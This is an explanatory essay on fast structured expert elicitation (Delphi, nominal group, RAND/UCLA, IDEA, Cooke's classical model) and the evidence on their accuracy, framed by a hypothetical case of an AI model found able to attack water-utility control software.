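# Fast structured expert consensus during a frontier AI emergency

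## What an AI emergency asks of experts, and how the consensus methods work

The Delphi method gets a joint answer from a group of experts without putting them in one room. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answers again in one or more further rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised it in the 1950s to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Several related methods followed. In one, the nominal group technique, a facilitator runs a meeting in which members write ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. Specialists use the term structured expert judgement for any fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates, usually with stated uncertainty.

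The first arguments for these procedures were criticisms of committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, complained that the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and that psychologists had found no significant correlation between that influence and competence in the problem. Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant talk and favor compromise. Brown (1968), at the same institute, noted in *Delphi Process* that people are reluctant to drop an opinion once they have voiced it in public.

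A frontier AI emergency is a sudden incident or newly found capability of a leading AI system that may cause serious harm before ordinary review can finish. Responders need expert judgement within days. The consensus methods were developed for settings with more time, such as long-range forecasting, medical guidelines and conservation, so it matters which of their steps improve the judgements and which only add time.

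### One emergency, three questions

In a hypothetical case, an outside tester sends an AI developer logs on a Tuesday. The logs appear to show the developer's newest model breaking into control software that several hundred water utilities use, with no human help after the first instruction. The model is already on sale to business customers. The company and the government both want advice by Friday.

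They first want to know whether the finding is real, which means knowing whether the model did this unaided, whether it did so against the version of the software that utilities run, and whether someone else can reproduce the result. Someone can test all of this, perhaps by Wednesday night. An expert's opinion can substitute for the test until then, but it is worth very little once the result arrives.

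They also want the probability that, if access to the model stays as it is, someone will use it to interrupt the water supply somewhere within 30 days. No test can settle this by Friday. The outcome will be known in 30 days, but one outcome is little evidence of how good the estimate was. If a panel said 20% and nothing happened, the panel may have been right, much too high or much too low. Judging a panel takes a run of estimates, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated panel gives 20%, about one in five happen, and its 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time.

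And then somebody has to do something: suspend the model for all customers, warn the utilities privately, publish the flaw, or wait for a patch. A recommended action depends on the probability, but it also depends on how the person recommending it weighs one loss against another. Suppose that suspending the model would remove the danger completely. Then suspension is worth it when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of suspending. Dividing through, that means acting when

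probability > cost of suspension / size of harm.

An expert who thinks the harm would be ten times as bad as the suspension should vote to suspend if the probability of an attack is above 10%, while one who thinks it would be three times as bad should do so only above 33%. If both put the probability at 20%, they will vote in opposite ways. Experts can also vote the same way when their estimates are far apart. An expert at 5% who rates the harm thirty times as bad as the suspension will vote to suspend, and so will one at 60% who rates it only twice as bad. Anyone reading the result would see a unanimous vote, but not that one expert thinks an attack is twelve times as likely as the other does.

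So a panel can do well on one question and badly on another. Engineers who can read the logs may get the facts right but have no special knowledge of who attacks water utilities. A panel whose probability estimate is badly wrong may still recommend the right action if that action is as easy and low-risk as a private warning.

The answers also depend on one another. Suppose an expert is 70% sure that the finding is real, and thinks that a real flaw would carry a 30% chance of an attack within the month. Ignoring attacks by other routes, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If the questionnaire doesn't specify whether to assume that the finding is real, one expert will write 30 and another with the same beliefs will write 21, and the organisers will mistake this for a real disagreement.

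### The classic Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND ran the first trial of the Delphi method in the early 1950s but could not publish it until about ten years later. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they gave their aim as the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could reach. They asked their experts to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount, and which industries it should target. According to the German technology site heise online, in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs.

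In the method's first use, the seven experts answered five questionnaires, about one a week. According to Brown, the organisers interviewed each expert after the first and third questionnaires to follow the reasoning and clear up ambiguities. The largest estimate of the number of bombs was about a hundred times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. heise online reports a final range of 167 to 360 bombs, which is closer to a ratio of two to one. But the experts' lists of target industries stayed quite distinct, and only steel appeared in all of them.

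Brown lays out the full sequence with an easier question, the size of the world's population in the year 2000. It takes four questionnaires.

1. Each expert gives an estimate, and also rates their own competence on that question from 1 to 4. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range (the band that holds the middle half of the answers).
2. The experts see the median and the band, revise if they want to, and give reasons. Those with low estimates cited better birth control, among other things; those with high ones cited medical advances.
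3. The experts see the new median and band with a summary of the reasons on both sides, and say which arguments they find unconvincing and why.
4. The experts see the counter-arguments as well, and answer for the last time. The median of these final answers is the group's answer.

Nobody on the panel knows who wrote what, but the organisers do. In the bombing study, they could hardly have held their interviews without knowing.

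RAND researchers described the request for reasons in different ways. In Brown's version, every participant explains their answer. In Dalkey's, organisers ask for a justification from those whose answers deviate markedly, for example by falling outside the middle band, and Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, likewise has them defend or re-evaluate their answers. That rule brings out unusual information, if the outlier has any, but the outlier can also change the number, which is quicker than writing an argument. This can lead to herding, which means moving towards the group's view because others hold it, without any new information. Anonymity removes some or all of the social reasons for herding, but changing an answer still takes less work than defending it.

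For questions about what to do, organisers usually ask experts to rate statements instead of giving estimates. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* (Jones, 1995) describes the usual order: experts write down their opinions freely, the organisers condense these into a list of statements, the experts rate their agreement with each one, and then they see the group's ratings and rate again. In one British study of cuts to junior hospital staff, each participant got back the 0-to-9 scale with a star on their own earlier answer and, under every number, the percentage of the panel that had chosen it. For the statement that hospital death rates would rise, the percentages from 0 up to 9 were 5, 3, 9, 4, 3, 18, 18, 12, 16 and 12. Showing only the median of 6, which indicates mild agreement, would have hidden the fact that 21% of the panel had answered 3 or below.

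### Panels that meet

The nominal group technique requires a meeting of a few hours, in person or by video call. Moss (2020), in *The Nominal Group Technique*, credits it to the American management researchers Delbecq and Van de Ven in 1971, though Jones places its origin in the 1960s. The University of Udine's *Nominal Group Technique (NGT)* describes four steps, following the handbook Delbecq and Van de Ven wrote with David Gustafson in 1975. Members first write down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea each, which the facilitator records. The group discusses every idea to clarify and evaluate it. Finally, members vote on the ideas in private, and the votes decide their order of priority.

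Organisers vary the group size and the number of votes. *Facilitating Groups* (2024), a North Dakota State University guide, describes groups of five or six who write silently for four to five minutes. The medical panels that Jones describes have nine to twelve members, who rank the ideas privately, see the rankings in a table, discuss them and rank again.

Only the vote is secret. Everyone hears who proposed each idea, and Jones notes that members with atypical opinions may face critical questioning from the others. The silent start gets every idea onto the list before the most confident speaker can frame the problem. In the water case, a nominal group could turn an open question about what to do into a ranked list of responses in a morning, but it wouldn't yield a probability. The ranking also compares only the options on the list, so the winner may be an option that every member thinks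 is poor but better than the others.

Medicine has a hybrid, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s to find out how often surgeons operate on the wrong people. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, go through it in detail. Staff first review the research and write a long list of specific scenarios. One of them concerns a patient with severe angina despite the best drugs, two diseased vessels, a heart that pumps out 30 to 50% of its blood at each beat, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Then comes the rating:

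- Working alone at home, each panellist rates the operation for every scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse).
- The panel meets for one or two days under an experienced moderator. Each member has a sheet that shows how all the first ratings fell, with their own marked. They talk mostly about the scenarios on which they differ, and they may rewrite a scenario or a definition that has confused people.
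- Each member rates everything again, individually.

A median of 7 to 9 makes the operation appropriate for that patient, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. If the ratings conflict badly, the operation is classed as uncertain whatever the median. The moderator doesn't push for agreement. The second rating is meant to show whether a disagreement is clinical or comes from fatigue or a misreading.

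This method handles a recommended action most directly, because it ties the recommendation to stated facts. Staff could split the water case into eight scenarios by varying three things: whether a second team has reproduced the attack, whether a patch exists, and whether the developer can still cut off access. Panellists could then rate "suspend the model" for all eight before anyone knew which was true. Two features would transfer badly, though. A rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms balance or that the rater can't judge, and in an emergency those call for different responses. The method also defines an appropriate procedure as one worth doing "exclusive of cost", but cost would be a major consideration in a suspension that would cut off thousands of customers.

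### Real-time Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Two newer designs try to fix specific weaknesses of the old Delphi. Real-time Delphi reduces waiting by eliminating rounds. Experts log in to a website at any time, rate each item, see the group's current ratings and comments, and can change their own answers until the site closes. In *Applying real-time Delphi methods*, Varndell, Fry and Elliott credit the idea to Gordon and Pease and report their own case, in which twelve Australian experts, mostly emergency nurses, judged which questions belonged in a survey on pain management. Panellists saw the median, range, interquartile range and everyone's anonymous comments next to each item.

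The nurses' study also had a consensus threshold, the level of agreement, fixed in advance, at which a panel counts a statement as agreed. At least 10 of the 12 members had to rate an item 7 or higher out of 9, and the item had to pass statistical tests of whether its ratings had stabilized.

The drawback of the live display is that experts don't all see the same thing. The last to log in may see eleven colleagues' answers before forming a view, while the first sees an almost empty page. This encourages anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls an expert's estimate towards it, whether or not it is informative. An organiser can reduce this risk by hiding the group's figures until the expert has entered a first answer, which seems easy to do for a probability question.

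The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. It puts far more effort into the first private answer. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 participants, as varied as possible, because age, publications and reputation are very poor guides to who will estimate well. The guide limits the protocol to scientific questions with numerical answers and excludes value judgements, so it covers the chance of an attack but not the decision to suspend.

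In the first round experts may consult anyone except each other. For a probability they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. The order is deliberate: someone who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and draw the limits too close. For the same reason Hemming and colleagues hold back background data until the first round is over, since experts can anchor even on irrelevant quantities in a briefing. (In an AI emergency this would be awkward. The briefing is probably the only thing the panel has.)

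For a quantity there is a fourth step, in which the expert states how confident they are that the truth lies between their limits. Suppose the question is how many utilities run the vulnerable software, and an expert answers at least 100, at most 400, probably 200, with 60% confidence. To compare experts, the analyst stretches everyone's limits to the same confidence level, often 80%. Each limit moves away from the best guess in the ratio 80/60:

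lower limit: 200 − (200 − 100) × 80/60 ≈ 67

upper limit: 200 + (400 − 200) × 80/60 ≈ 467

All the experts then receive a graph of everyone's estimates, labelled by codename. A facilitator leads a discussion by email, by phone or in person, and uses contrasting answers to ask what could make the true value high or low. The discussion lets experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, as with the 30 and the 21 above. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst takes separate plain averages of the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits.

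Averaging limits is quick, and everyone understands it, but it can do odd things. If one expert is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 10 and another that it lies between 90 and 100, the average interval is 45 to 55, which both consider wrong. The alternative is an equal-weight pool, also called a linear pool, which is the simple average of the experts' probability distributions; it would leave half of the weight at each end. Hemming and colleagues concede that two large comparisons found the averaging of limits to perform poorly against methods that combine fitted distributions, and they keep it for its speed. For the probability of a single event the problem disappears, because the equal-weight pool is just the mean of the experts' probabilities. (Some organisers weight the experts unequally, according to their results on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon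 know.)

In their worked example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on Rib Reef, part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all the experts but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less. The other expert, codenamed LouLou, gave a guess so high that it raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including LouLou, changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true density of 0.14.

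That was partly a success for discussion, but the first-round median was already 0.50 or below. Dalkey points out that a median estimate is always at least as close to the truth as the estimates of half the group. If the truth lies below the median, everyone who answered above the median is further off, and if it lies above, everyone who answered below is. The mean has no such guarantee. Here, the mean of 10.16 was further from the truth than every individual answer except LouLou's.

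### Where the time goes

The published timetables for these methods vary enormously, and hardly any of the variation has to do with how long experts need to think.

| Exercise | Format | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| RAND long-range forecasts, 1964 (Brown) | four questionnaires | about two months between questionnaires |
| Graduate students forecasting the economy, 1966 (Brown) | four questionnaires | six weeks |
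| Graduate students answering almanac questions, 1967 (Dalkey) | four rounds for each set of five questions | one afternoon |
| Australian nurses, 2019 (Varndell and colleagues) | real-time Delphi | six weeks |
| Typical IDEA exercise (Hemming and colleagues) | two rounds, up to 20–30 questions | two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation |

Dalkey's students were free all afternoon, so they could complete four rounds in it. Their answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, and Dalkey couldn't tell whether this was because they were tired or because they had nothing more to learn. The nurses' survey, by contrast, stayed open from 1 February to 14 March, even though it took 38 minutes on average in a pilot test and 58 of the 74 original items reached the threshold within the first week. Varndell and colleagues count that period as 35 days, although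 the dates span 42. It was still shorter than the multi-round Delphi studies in emergency nursing that they cite, which took from 60 to 273 days.

Hemming and colleagues give the best breakdown of a remote exercise. Organisers send invitations at least three weeks before the first group call and telephone anyone who hasn't replied in three or four days. Experts then get about two weeks for the first round, with another one or two for stragglers. Analysis is fiddly because people type the lowest estimate into the wrong box, answer in tonnes instead of kilograms, or leave blanks, and someone has to ask what they meant. Most of the recruiting could happen before any emergency, and there is almost no waiting if everyone takes part at the same time. For face-to-face work, Hemming and colleagues suggest at most 15 to 20 questions a day.

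Wording the questions is harder to speed up. A usable question fixes the place, the period, the unit and the conditions, and Hemming and colleagues want at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to read the drafts. In the water case, nobody can write "interrupt the supply at one or more utilities within 30 days, if access stays as it is" until they know roughly what is in the logs. The review is worth doing even when the deadline is Friday, because if panelists read one question in three different ways, the panel needs another round, which takes longer than the review.

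### Agreement and accuracy

Five experts might first answer the earlier 30-day question with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The organisers would then send back the median and the middle band, with no reasons and no new evidence, and the experts would answer again.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 15, 15, 20, 30, 60 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 31 | 28 |
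| Gap between highest and lowest | 75 points | 45 points |
| Middle band | 10 to 40 | 15 to 30 |

The panel now agrees much more closely by any measure of spread, and the middle band is half as wide as it was. Suppose the organisers had set the consensus threshold at three quarters of the panel within 10 points of the median. Two of the five experts were that close in the first round and four were in the second, so agreement rose from 40% to 80% and the panel can announce a consensus. Yet the experts learned only what the others thought, and no new facts about water utilities, attackers or the model.

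The numbers alone don't show whether the second set of answers is better. The expert who moved from 80% to 60% may have misread the question at first, in which case the change corrected part of an error. Or that expert may have been the only one who knew that a criminal group already had access to the model, in which case the panel lost some of its best information. This is the argument for passing on reasons along with numbers. If the expert had cited the criminal group as the reason for answering 80%, the other four would have known about it too.

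The choice between the mean and the median can affect the decision more than the second round does. If officials had decided to suspend the model at any probability above 25%, then in both rounds they would suspend it if they used the mean but not if they used the median. An organiser who chooses between the two after seeing the answers is in effect making the decision for them.

Real panels usually converge in this way. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found pronounced convergence in most of RAND's exercises, with the spread falling from one round to the next. A year earlier, Dalkey had listed social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information from the feedback as possible causes, but said nobody could yet tell how much each contributed. In one RAND experiment, 23 people answered twenty almanac questions and then answered them again after feedback. A control group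 of 11 was only asked to reconsider, with no feedback and no reminder of its first answers. Dalkey reports that the two groups converged by about the same amount on all but two of the questions, while Brown, who had written up the experiment with Helmer, says that the feedback group reached a sharper consensus. Both report that the feedback group's second answers were no more accurate than the control group's. These were small groups answering trivia, so the result may not carry over to specialists who hold different pieces of evidence. It does show that a narrowing spread is weak evidence that panelists have learned from one another.

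Nasa, Jain and Juneja (2021), in *Delphi methodology in healthcare research*, report that health researchers have set the percentage agreement required for consensus anywhere from 50 to 97, and have chosen it arbitrarily. In one review they cite, only 68% of studies had defined consensus in advance. A panel without a definition can usually find one that fits its results. Nasa and colleagues would instead stop the rounds once answers are stable, meaning that they change little from one round to the next, because a consensus that appeared only in the last round might have vanished in another. A stable panel may still be split, which is useful to know in an emergency because officials can then see that another round won't help.

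Harold Sackman, also at RAND, thought the problem went deeper than loose thresholds. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted rigorous questionnaires in its place. Jones answers that many of these criticisms apply to badly run studies rather than to the method itself. That defence seems fair but limited, and Jones concedes that a panel can agree out of "collective ignorance rather than wisdom", and that only comparison with observed events can show which it was. That comparison takes a day for the tester's logs. For the 30-day probability, it takes a month and then many more questions of the same sort. It may never be possible for a vote to suspend the model, because nobody will see what would have happened had the model stayed on sale.

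## Experiments on whether structured groups are more accurate

Many experiments on Delphi use almanac questions because the experimenter already knows the answers and can easily compare the group's answers with them. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes a long series of experiments that RAND ran in 1968 with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 and the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey thought the task was a reasonable stand-in for expert opinion because the students all knew something relevant but didn't know the answers.

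Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error using the ratio of the group's median to the true value. The error is the absolute value of that ratio's natural logarithm, so an error of 0.7 means that the median was about double or half the true value.

### Meetings against questionnaires

In one RAND experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions in meetings and ten by anonymous questionnaire. The meetings were fairly disciplined, with a randomly chosen leader who had the group list everything it knew, work out several ways to estimate the answer and judge how solid each one was. The questionnaire median was still closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the meeting's answer was closer on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaire would do at least this well about 13%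 of the time by chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the questionnaire is more accurate.

A second experiment used both procedures in sequence. Twenty-three students answered 20 questions, saw the median and middle band of the group's answers, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. After the feedback, the group median improved on 8 questions and worsened on 4. After the discussion, it improved on 9 and worsened on 8.

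The best result for Delphi came from Campbell, who had teams of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some teams used Delphi, while the others could talk freely and use any method they chose. By Dalkey's account, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. Campbell later had all the teams discuss some of the indices face to face, which made the Delphi teams' answers worse in 7 cases out of 9 and improved the other teams' answers in 6 out of 9.

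In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Compared with the plain average of people's separate answers, Delphi won in twelve studies, lost in two, and tied in two. They found no consistent sign that it beat other structured procedures. These counts treat narrow and large wins alike. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong reduced the five wins over discussion groups to three by dropping two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions.

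Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison of four methods, with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania in 44 groups, most of them of four to six people. Eleven groups used each method: ordinary meetings, a two-round Delphi on computers, the nominal group technique, or a prediction market. For numerical questions, the nominal group technique amounts to estimating alone, talking, and estimating again. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the true answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate. In each one-hour session, the group estimated ten percentages. For one of them, students learned that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the figure for 2000.

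| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Gain over one person's first estimate | Gain over the average of first estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | not measured | not measured |

The differences between the four methods in the first column are not statistically significant and varied a lot between questions. On a question about overweight children, the meetings were off by 14 points on average and the Delphi groups by about 4. On one about motor vehicle production, the Delphi groups were off by nearly 16 points and the meetings by 10. Delphi's overall lead of 1.6 points could easily change with another ten questions.

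The markets did worse than Graefe and Armstrong had expected, they suspect because traders could move the price but couldn't explain their reasons. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* also reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts, in which markets did as well as Delphi. Neither result gives an official with a few days much reason to set up a market instead of sending a questionnaire.

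### Averaging and the second round

The last two columns of the table show that most of the Delphi groups' gain came from averaging. The whole procedure reduced error by 3.60 points compared with a typical member's first estimate. Just averaging the first estimates would have achieved about 3.06 points of that reduction, or 85%. The feedback and second round account for the remaining 0.54.

Even the half-point gain may overstate the benefit of the second round. Graefe and Armstrong used the median of the second-round answers as the Delphi result but compared it with the mean of the first-round answers. Some of the gain could come from switching from the mean to the median, which doesn't require a second round.

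Dalkey's larger set of questions also shows a small gain. Between the first and second rounds, the group median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80. So when the median changed, it improved about 64% of the time. None of the eleven groups worsened on more questions than it improved on.

Dalkey's explanation rests on the finding that students who kept their first answer tended to be closer to the truth than those who changed it. Suppose the true figure is 100, three people say 110 and two say 200, for a mean of 146. If the first three keep their answers and the other two lower theirs to 170, the mean falls to 134. The estimate improves even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. This works only if the people who keep their answers are better informed, rather than just more stubborn.

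Feedback seems to be necessary for most of this gain. In two experiments, groups reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's, one after a day and the other after half an hour. Over the forty questions, 13 medians improved and 16 got worse. Dalkey writes that the same groups showed definite improvement once they got feedback, but only one did, with 9 medians better and 5 worse. The other had 6 of each, so the effect can't be very robust.

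Circulating reasons didn't make the students more accurate either. Dalkey had one group explain any answer outside the middle band and then showed that whole group a summary of the explanations, while a control group saw only the numbers. But no new facts came in during these sessions. Dalkey warned that although there may be little to gain from "piling opinion on opinion", the result might not hold for hard information. In an AI emergency, that could be one panellist's knowledge that a criminal group already has access to the model.

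Asking for a range may have helped more. In one experiment, thirty students answered each question with three numbers instead of one. They judged that the truth had a 25% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 75% chance of being below the third. Between rounds, the group's middle estimate improved on 10 questions and worsened on only 1, the best result in the series. The experiment had no control group, but the students had no trouble giving the three numbers, so an organiser can ask for them with little risk.

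The students' average rating of their own confidence or competence on a question indicated how accurate the group's answer was, especially when combined with the spread of first answers. Where self-ratings were high and the first answers were close together, the average error was 0.14, or about 15%. Where self-ratings were high but the first answers were far apart, it was 1.58, which means that the median was off by a factor of nearly five. Agreement that exists before participants see each other's answers is therefore worth reporting to officials. Agreement that appears only after feedback is much less useful, and Dalkey found that the second round narrowed the spread by more than the gain in accuracy justified. The self-ratings couldn't be used to pick out the best people, since the subgroup with the highest self-ratings was never more accurate than the whole group.

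### Discussion under the IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol, participants hold a discussion between two private estimates. Discussion helped a group correct a wild estimate in the starfish example, although the RAND results might seem to be a reason to avoid it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* adds that the dialogue can reveal rival causal explanations worth investigating, which would be useful to an emergency team even if no estimate changed.

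Evidence of accuracy is harder to find than evidence of agreement. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts scored how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses. After discussion, the standard error around the experts' scores was lower for 85% of the vertebrate scores and 88% of the plant scores, which suggests closer agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites earlier work in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate and IDEA compared well with prediction markets. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note that specialists still disagree about how to handle interaction between experts and whether to give some experts more weight than others.

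### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke addresses the second dispute by testing the experts. He published his method, the classical model, in 1991 at the Delft University of Technology, and risk analysts have since used it on subjects from airport safety to volcanoes. Experts answer seed questions alongside the real ones. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, gives three uses for the seed questions: to measure how well each expert judges uncertainty, to set each expert's weight, and to check the combined result.

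For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: one with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These cut the range of possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bands in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N seed questions, the analyst works out the proportions s in which the answers actually fell. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula for the discrepancy:

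r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy of r or more by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, an approximation that improves with more questions. A score near 1 means that the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities, and a score near 0 means that they almost certainly don't.

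An expert could score well on this by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also has an *information* score. The analyst first sets a range for each question, a little wider than all the experts' answers and the truth. If b is the share of that range that each band covers, the score for one question in the simplest version is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ),

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. The narrower the middle bands, the higher it is. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

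Suppose ten seed questions each have a range from 0 to 100, and the true answers are 12, 28, 40, 47, 49, 52, 54, 61, 73 and 88. For every question, Expert A, who is cautious, gives 20, 50 and 80, while Expert B, who is very sure, gives 45, 50 and 55.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Discrepancy r | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
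| Information | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

For example, A's discrepancy is 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89. B's information score is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.45) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.05) ≈ 1.76.

Both experts have the same best guess on every question, so they would have scored equally on best guesses alone. But B's 90% intervals missed six answers out of ten. B scores almost eight times as high as A on information but still gets almost no weight, as Cooke intended, because statistical accuracy, unlike information, can vary by many orders of magnitude. The cutoff is there so that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected score only by stating what they really believe. The analyst chooses the cutoff by trying various levels and keeping the one at which the combined forecast scores best on the seeds. This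 often gives no weight to experts with good scores.

Averaging the two distributions with equal weights gives a 90% interval from about 22 to 78 on the same figures. This interval contains the same eight answers as A's and is slightly narrower, so the equal-weight pool does slightly better than A alone on the model's measures. B's overconfidence does little damage because half of the pool comes from A, whose wide limits preserve the tails. The example shows why equal weights can be hard to beat, though it is invented and proves nothing about real panels.

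### Performance weights against equal weights

Real experts differ enough in accuracy to make weighting tempting. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* covers 530 experts in 49 studies carried out since 2006. Only 140, about a quarter, had a statistical accuracy score of 0.05 or more. That standard is lenient in the many studies with ten seed questions, where an expert would score 0.10 even if four answers fell outside their 90% intervals, two above and two below. Most studies had one or two experts who met the standard. Within a study, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

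In these studies the performance-weighted pool tended to beat the equal-weight pool. However, the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and a method that picks the experts who did best on ten questions will look good on those ten. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights on some of the seed questions and score the pool on the rest.

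Two groups of critics tried this with their own software, but *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) disputes their numbers. Lin and Cheng reanalysed 28 studies from the Delft archive. Cooke couldn't match six of them to any study in the archive, and on others their scores differed sharply from the published ones. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng gave the performance-weighted pool a score of 0.000006 and the equal-weight pool 0.13, while the published scores were 0.25 and 0.14. Cooke concedes that some of the published values came from old software that handled very low scores crudely, which might explain part of the gap in one study. These are good reasons to distrust Lin and Cheng's totals, but they don't answer the objection to testing weights on the same questions used to set them.

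Flandoli and colleagues cross-validated four studies, but Cooke found that their program optimised the weights incorrectly. Cooke recalculated two of the four using code that Eggstaff's team had checked against the standard software. The figures below are Cooke's, calculated on seeds that were not used to set the weights. The last column averages the product of the other two measures over all the ways of splitting the seeds, so it differs from the product of the two figures shown.

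| Study | Weights | Statistical accuracy | Information | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pbearl" (7 seeds to set weights, 8 to test) | performance | 0.149 | 0.617 | 0.072 |
| | equal | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.046 |
| Vesuvius (8 to set weights, 8 to test) | performance | 0.277 | 1.176 | 0.231 |
| | equal | 0.520 | 0.756 | 0.380 |

Each method has the higher combined score in one of the two studies. Cooke's correction made performance weights look worse in both; Flandoli and colleagues had reported them ahead on Vesuvius, by 0.377 to 0.365. Two studies can't settle which method is better in general, but in both of them performance weighting gave narrower ranges and lower statistical accuracy. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. An engineer choosing between designs may want the narrower range, but for an official estimating how bad an attack on water utilities could get, a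 range that misses the true value would probably do more harm than a wide one.

Cooke has a clearer result on a third way of combining experts' estimates, the harmonic mean of their distributions. An analyst who averages the limits of experts' ranges, as in the IDEA protocol, is in effect using this method. Its statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine of them. Averaging the distributions with equal weights did substantially better and needs no seed questions, so a panel that estimates ranges should do that instead, although it takes a few more minutes on a computer.

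### From almanac questions to an emergency

These experiments leave out the differences in rank and specialist knowledge that a group would have in an emergency. Graefe and Armstrong held meetings without a hierarchy, and they expect ordinary meetings to do worse where members outrank one another. They also expect structured methods to gain more when members can tell each other something new, as specialists in software and in water supply could, whereas their students had much the same general knowledge. Rowe and Wright likewise think that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might beat the usual laboratory version. All of this favours structure in an emergency, but these are expectations, and the measured advantage over an ordinary meeting is small.

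The finding on averaging seems the safest to apply in an emergency, because it depends mostly on arithmetic. Averaging also takes almost no time. Graefe and Armstrong's Delphi groups completed two rounds on ten questions in an hour, including the training video. If there is time for only one step, it should be collecting separate, private estimates and averaging them.

The evidence also fits some questions better than others. Estimating how many utilities run the vulnerable software is similar to what the students did. Estimating the chance of an attack within 30 days is less similar, because nobody can work it out from general knowledge and no almanac will contain the answer. There is no evidence of this kind for the decision to suspend the model. Dalkey notes that the RAND experiments dealt only with factual judgements, and that most people at the time saw no clear sense in which a value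 judgement could be accurate.

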